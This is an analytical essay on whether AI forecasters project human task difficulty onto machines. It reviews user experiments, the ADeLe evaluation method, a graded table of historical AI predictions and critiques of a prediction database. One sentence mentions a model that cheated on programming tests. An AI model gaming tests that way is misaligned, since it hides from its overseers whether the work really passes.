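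The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful exchanges with the chatbot Dewey and then two failures. About half saw failures that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw equally useless but stranger ones. The strange failures reduced estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen strange failures chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second had used it.

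Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as projection, since a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be incompetent, while Dewey was accurate most of the time. This interpretation fits Dewey, but the experiment did not test whether a strange answer is a sign of poor matching in chatbots generally. It may be, so a parent who had seen only five exchanges was not obviously wrong to be put off.

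*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no similar reaction to errors on easy tasks, although the researchers had expected one and had registered their hypotheses in advance. In the experiment, 577 American adults each watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

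More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams mattered much less. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a secondary measure, how useful people expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered expectations slightly more.

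This null result is weaker evidence against projection than it looks. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. On a 50-cent reward, a 5-point difference in confidence is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed an effect of this size. They suggest another explanation for the result, that people don't mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is easy to see. People rely on calculators, for example, which can multiply large numbers but cannot hold a conversation. In the study, participants watched the diagrams become steadily simpler or more complex, which made the pattern fairly obvious.

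### Predicting from what a task demands

Researchers have also looked for a better predictor of a machine's success than how hard people find the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates every question on 18 scales. Some scales measure mental demands such as reasoning and attention, and others measure knowledge of particular fields. A few cover features that can distort a test score, such as how long the question is, how unusual it is, and how hard it is to guess the answer.

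Human difficulty combines the different demands of a question into one number. Suppose 70% of people fail one question because it asks for an obscure date, and 70% fail another because it takes eight steps of logic. The two are equally difficult by that measure, although ADeLe gives them very different profiles. A language model trained on most of the web may answer the first easily but struggle with the second.

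The method has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on the 18 scales by following written rubrics. The collection has 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.
2. The AI system under study answers the questions, and a separate program, called an assessor, learns which combinations of demands lead that system to fail.
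3. Given the ratings of a new question, the assessor predicts whether the system will answer it correctly.

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed. ChatGPT solved 82% of Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems, so someone who knew nothing about the problems would have been right 82% of the time by always predicting success.

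The scales still reflect human ideas, since Zhou and colleagues adapted many of them from research on human intelligence, along with work on animals and AI, and wanted people to be able to understand them. A machine may also solve a problem without facing the demands a person would notice, as Ken Thompson's chess tables did by replacing foresight with memory. But the method estimates how much each demand matters from each system's own results, without presuming that a high rating means a task is hard for a machine. A human-like category therefore cannot by itself cause the mistake that Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made.

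ADeLe is less useful for long-range forecasts, because an assessor needs results from an existing system. The assessor can predict which new questions today's model will fail, but predicting when a later model will pass them still requires estimating how fast models' abilities will improve.

### From participants to forecasters

The experiments on people are also limited as evidence about expert forecasts. Almost all the participants were members of the public recruited online, and they were predicting how existing systems would perform. Herbert Simon and Geoffrey Hinton knew far more about machines and were forecasting years ahead. An expert may project less, as Paul Christiano did when he allowed for Olympiad problems that are hard for students but easy to solve by calculation. But an expert who looks further ahead has less evidence about the machine, and so may have to rely more on the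 comparison with humans. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

It is also uncertain how often human difficulty is a bad guide to machine performance. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) estimated the difficulty of test questions from people's answers and found that neural networks did worse on the questions that people found harder. METR later found that models also did worse on software tasks that take people longer. ChatGPT's flat record across easy and hard school mathematics questions in 2023 was not typical of all machines or tasks, and newer models may follow the human order of difficulty more closely than it did, or less. A forecaster who projected human difficulty onto a model could be badly wrong about mathematics but roughly right about software.

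A more direct test would be to have AI researchers forecast when machines will be able to do each of a hundred tasks, and separately measure how hard people find those tasks. If the researchers had projected human difficulty onto machines, their dates would be too late for tasks that people find hard and too early for tasks that people find easy. The test would take years to score, but nobody would have to guess afterwards what the forecasters had been thinking.

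## How often the error occurred, and which forecasts avoided it

The table applies the test for old forecasts to 39 predictions made between 1955 and 2024. It includes only those whose makers left some clue to their reasoning and whose outcome is fairly clear. It omits Donald Michie's 1972 poll because nobody recorded the respondents' reasons, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2050 because its outcome is still open. An optimistic error means the forecaster expected too much of machines, or expected it too soon.

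| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Projection | Assumption | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Dartmouth organisers | A significant advance in one summer | Difficulty | Inferred | The problems took decades | Optimistic |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer chess champion by 1967 | None | Absent | 1997 | Optimistic |
| 1958 | US Navy, in The New York Times | The perceptron will lead to a walking, conscious machine | Linked abilities | Inferred | It did not | Optimistic |
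| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any human work by 1980 | None | Absent | They could not | Optimistic |
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | No program will know which "pen" holds the box | None | Absent | Chatbots know | Pessimistic |
| 1961 | Shannon | Recognizing patterns may take a new type of computer | None | Absent | Right about the design, wrong about the hardware | Pessimistic |
| 1962 | Good | Machine intelligence takes off in 1978 | None | Absent | It did not | Optimistic |
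| 1965 | Dreyfus | The programs of 1965 will not grow into general intelligence | None | Absent | Right | None |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | No digital computer will handle everyday language | Method | Stated | Chatbots do | Pessimistic |
| 1966 | Papert | Much of a vision system in one summer | Difficulty | Inferred | It took decades | Optimistic |
| 1967 | Minsky | Machines master most of the intellect within a generation | Linked abilities | Inferred | They did not | Optimistic |
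| 1968 | McCarthy | A program beats Levy by 1978 | Method | Inferred | Levy won | Optimistic |
| 1968 | Levy | No program beats him by 1978 | None | Absent | Right | None |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | Adding layers to perceptrons will be sterile | None | Absent | Today's networks have many layers | Pessimistic |
| 1978 | Levy | Computer chess champion in 1988–1998 | None | Absent | 1997 | None |
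| 1979 | Hofstadter | No pure chess program will beat everyone | Method, linked abilities | Stated | Deep Blue beat the champion | Pessimistic |
| 1981 | Fifth Generation planners | Machines converse and translate in ten years | None | Absent | They did not | Optimistic |
| 1984 | Lenat | Cyc learns by reading after about ten years | Linked abilities | Inferred | It did not | Optimistic |
| 1986 | Levy's rating graph | Computer chess champion in 1994 | None | Absent | 1997 | Optimistic |
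| 1988 | Moravec | General intelligence by 2010 | Linked abilities | Inferred | It did not arrive | Optimistic |
| 1989 | Kasparov | No computer will ever be chess champion | Linked abilities | Stated | 1997 | Pessimistic |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Computer chess champion by 1998 or 2000 | None | Absent | 1997 | Pessimistic |
| 1993 | Hsieh | Chess champion in about 1996, but not Deep Blue | Method | Stated | Deep Blue, 1997 | Pessimistic |
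| 1993 | Hyatt | Computer chess champion in 2010–2020 | None | Absent | 1997 | Pessimistic |
| 1997 | Hut | Go may take a hundred years | None | Absent | 2016 | Pessimistic |
| 1997 | Fotland | A strong Go program must play as people do | Method | Stated | Random simulated games worked better | Pessimistic |
| 1997 | The New York Times | A Go champion program will be near real intelligence | Linked abilities | Stated | AlphaGo only played Go | Optimistic |
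| 2007 | Hsu | Go champion by 2017, using brute force | None | Absent | 2016, by another method | None on the date |
| 2011 | Levesque | A machine that passes Winograd schemas very probably thinks | Linked abilities | Stated | Networks passed but failed childishly easy questions | Optimistic |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Go programs overtake people in 2015 | None | Absent | 2016 | Optimistic |
| 2014 | Coulom | Go in about ten years | None | Absent | 2016 | Pessimistic |
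| 2016 | Hinton | No need to train more radiologists | Linked abilities | Inferred | Their number grew | Optimistic |
| 2016 | Ng | AI can soon automate any one-second mental task | Difficulty | Stated | Mixed | Optimistic |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | No pure language model will learn to add | Method | Stated | GPT-3 added small numbers | Pessimistic |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | Larger GPTs stop improving soon after GPT-3 | None | Absent | They kept improving | Pessimistic |
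| 2022 | LeCun | No text-trained model will learn that objects move with a table | Method | Inferred | ChatGPT knew | Pessimistic |
| 2022 | Steinhardt | About 70% on the MATH test in a year | None | Absent | 69.6% | None |
| 2022 | Marcus | GPT-4 will still produce fluent falsehoods | None | Absent | Right | None |
| 2024 | Tao | Hard FrontierMath problems resist for several years | None | Absent | Under two years | Pessimistic |

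Nine of these forecasts state an assumption that AI is human-like, another nine have only an inferred one, and 21 do not rely on one. Six of the nine that state the assumption depend on it: Dreyfus on everyday language, Hofstadter and Kasparov on chess, Hsieh on Deep Blue, and Fotland and The New York Times on Go. Levesque, Ng, and Bender and Koller had separate arguments about statistics or training data, so their forecasts could be supported without it.

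Thirty-three of the 39 forecasts missed, and projection clearly caused six of those errors. It may have contributed to the errors in the nine inferred cases, though probably not to McCarthy's or LeCun's. Fifteen of the 21 forecasts without projection also missed, three of them by no more than three years.

Six of the nine stated assumptions belong to pessimists, and eight of the nine inferred ones to optimists. A sceptic who says a machine will never do something usually has to name what it lacks, whereas an optimist can point to recent progress without stating any assumptions. The evidence that projection made people too pessimistic is therefore much better than the evidence that it made them too optimistic. Some of the grades are also debatable. Minsky argued in 1967 from a list of successes, much as Simon had ten years earlier, and a stricter reader would move him to the "absent" group.

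These counts don't measure how common the error was among all forecasts, because famous forecasts are not a random sample. People remember the ones that failed badly, and critics have repeated some of these because they illustrate projection. Successful projections attract less attention. For example, Anthropic's remedy for the model that cheated on programming tests came from a comparison with people, and it worked.

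### The database of 95 dates

Larger collections avoid some of this selection but have other problems. The best known is a database of 257 AI predictions from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 give a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing to the predictions.

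That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database recorded how people arrived at their predictions, not who was an expert. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries in the misread column, and seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained opinion or a layperson's reliance on experts. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good therefore each appear on both sides of the comparison, and Brad Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, is classed as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

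Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date in forecasts made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the last group. These differences don't show that experts are more accurate, because the median dates are still in the future and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

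Forecasts whose outcomes are already known allow a better comparison. The 2022 tournament with a question about Olympiad gold had 169 participants, and 38 of its short-term questions, on AI and other subjects, had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But superforecasters have proven records, so experts may still be more accurate than ordinary people.

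Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions in the database that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that the newer ones suffered from the same biases. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this resemblance is weak evidence of shared biases. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away, so predictions with short timelines are bound to be overrepresented among the failures.

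AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the database with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates, survey averages and some other doubtful entries. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years ahead, which was the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The early forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, although six predictions are a small sample.

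The 65 predictions are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser assigned five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but subtracting 46 from 65 leaves only 19.) The futurists talked to one another on the same mailing lists, and one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute that commissioned the search. If members of such a circle share a mistaken assumption, it enters the database many times. A search by people from another field might have found quite different forecasts.

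### Collections that ask for reasons

A collection of forecasts can show how common projection is only if it records the reasoning behind them, which the original database hardly does. Its eight categories separate models from philosophical arguments and plain opinions, but they do not show what the forecaster assumed about machines. About two thirds of the entries are under "expert authority", so they offer little reasoning to examine.

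Müller and Bostrom came closer to a test in 2012 and 2013, when they asked 170 respondents which research approaches would contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs, and then when such a machine would exist. They wanted to know, for instance, whether people who thought robots with bodies were crucial would give later dates. About 35% of respondents chose "embodied systems" and 48% chose cognitive science, but none of the choices had a relevant correlation with the dates. This is only mild evidence against the idea that belief in a humanlike route makes people expect AI later, because someone can think that studying human minds would help without thinking that a machine has to copy them.

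More recent projects collect far more of forecasters' written reasoning. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words in which panel members explained their forecasts. They examined the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress, rather than whether forecasters compared the machine to a person. Other researchers could use such explanations to study projection. They could grade each explanation for assumptions that the machine is like a person, without seeing the forecast, then wait to find out which forecasts were right.

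In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's organisers say they hope to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions such as how well AI will do on a hard programming test by 2030, and then examine those forecasters' other beliefs.

Hand-picked collections of predictions are less useful for measuring error rates. One reader preferred jessicata's list in *2025 in AI predictions* to a prediction market's because of its selection, but the same selection makes it unsuitable for calculating how often any mistake occurs.

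*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the non-technical assumptions in prominent arguments about whether AI will transform society, but does not count forecasts. It focuses on assumptions about whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead a forecast should look, and what course technology takes over the long run. Only the disagreement about biology leaves much room for projection. The other two concern how to read history, and people with identical views of minds and machines can disagree about them.

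### Trends, limits and ranges

Forecasters who avoided projection mostly did so by extending a measured trend, describing what a particular kind of program could not do, or giving a range of dates.

| Method | Hits, or misses by three years at most | Clear misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Levy's chess graph (1986), Kurzweil on chess (1990), Yamashita on Go (2011) | Adams on technology (1909), Moravec on AGI (1988), Regan's count of Go skill levels (2014) |
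| Limits of a kind of program | Shannon on neural networks (1963), Dreyfus on the programs of 1965, Levy's bet (1968), Marcus on GPT-4 (2022) | Bar-Hillel on translation (1960), Minsky and Papert on extra layers (1969), Yudkowsky on GPT (2021) |
| Range of dates | Levy on chess (1978) | Good on AI (1959 and 1970), Hyatt on chess (1993) |

The successful trend forecasts extended past trends in playing strength, which was also what they were trying to predict. Moravec extended computing power, so he needed a further assumption to reach a forecast about intelligence. He also belongs in this table, despite the inferred projection, because he got his date from a trend. The American historian Henry Adams started with a quantity even less related to what he was predicting. Fisher and Severini recount that he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction, extended the resulting law to thought,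 and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kenneth Regan did measure playing strength, but he assumed steady progress from one skill level to the next.

Statements about programs were accurate when they were limited to the programs they described. In 1963 Shannon wrote, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two". The largest had a few thousand cells, and nobody knew how to connect enough of them to simulate a brain. The method that made such networks widely useful became well known in 1986. Bar-Hillel also understood the programs of his day, as did Minsky and Papert, but all three went on to predict what any extension or successor could do. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake about larger versions of GPT.

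Most ranges were too narrow. Good's 1959 range ran from about 1972 to 1989, and in 1970 he moved it to 1984–2004 for a machine far cleverer than any person, but both ranges were wrong. John McCarthy gave a much wider range in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI would take "five to 500 years" and needed conceptual breakthroughs. His forecast would be wrong only if AI arrived before 1982 or had still not arrived by 2477. This range honestly expressed his ignorance, but it was too wide to help anyone plan a research budget.

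### Do models beat experts?

Armstrong and colleagues claim that models predict AI better than expert judgement does. They note that in many other fields simple formulas outperform the experts who designed them, and that judgement is worst where experts get no quick feedback, as with dates for human-level AI. Their main evidence from AI forecasting is Ray Kurzweil's record. Volunteers rated over 40% of his predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, while he rated them far more generously himself. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

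This inference is weak because Kurzweil used both to make the predictions, and nobody graded a comparable set made without a model. The results of his predictions for 2019, which he made in the same book with the same model, weaken it further. According to figures on Slashdot, 34 volunteers rated only 12% of them as true, 12% as weakly true and 52% as false.

Because of the misread column, Armstrong and Sotala unintentionally compared predictions based on "expert authority" with predictions based on anything else, including models, and found almost the same spread of dates. Grace suggests that whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Knowing that someone mentioned a model therefore helps little in predicting the date they gave, and not at all in judging whether it is right.

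Levy's forecasts are the best test, because he used both methods on the same question. His rating graph came much closer to the date of Deep Blue's victory than his later personal guess did. Jacob Steinhardt's itemised forecast of the 2023 MATH score also did well. But on Go, Rémi Coulom's reluctant guess of ten years was far better than Regan's calculation of 99 years. The record supports Armstrong and colleagues' claim for models of a quantity that people have measured repeatedly, such as chess ratings, but not for models of general intelligence, which nobody has measured in that way.

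### Other explanations for the errors

Two analyses found little support for the popular explanation that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI (r = −0.017). Other explanations are better supported, and each accounts for some forecast better than projection does.

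**Incentives.** In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when funding was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". AI Impacts found that people who volunteer public forecasts tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. This may be because people with exciting views are more likely to speak up, rather than because they exaggerate on purpose. Incentives are the most plausible explanation for Elon Musk's promise of a million self-driving cars within a year, since his company sold the cars and he had reason to make the promise whatever he believed about how machines think. Sceptics can have incentives too. Kasparov had a title to defend, though he also stated an anthropomorphic assumption.

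Darrach, a journalist, attributed to Minsky a forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Careless reporting best explains this forecast. The database lists Darrach as an expert, which shows how a journalist's claims can end up in the data that later researchers analyse.

Coulom's forecast failed because DeepMind used a new method that combined tree search with neural networks. He had not compared programs to people. Shannon had warned in 1963 that forecasters extend past trends and cannot foresee "the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution". Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish *grind*, steady work whose length people can estimate, from *insight*, whose timing they can't predict. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight.

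Expert dates for AI are much less stable than their precision suggests. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved by 48 years. Overconfidence best explains Good's 1962 forecast, since he had avoided projecting human difficulty onto machines. He gave a range for the cost, from about 50 million to five billion dollars, because he knew his estimate was rough, but he gave a single year, 1978, for the date.
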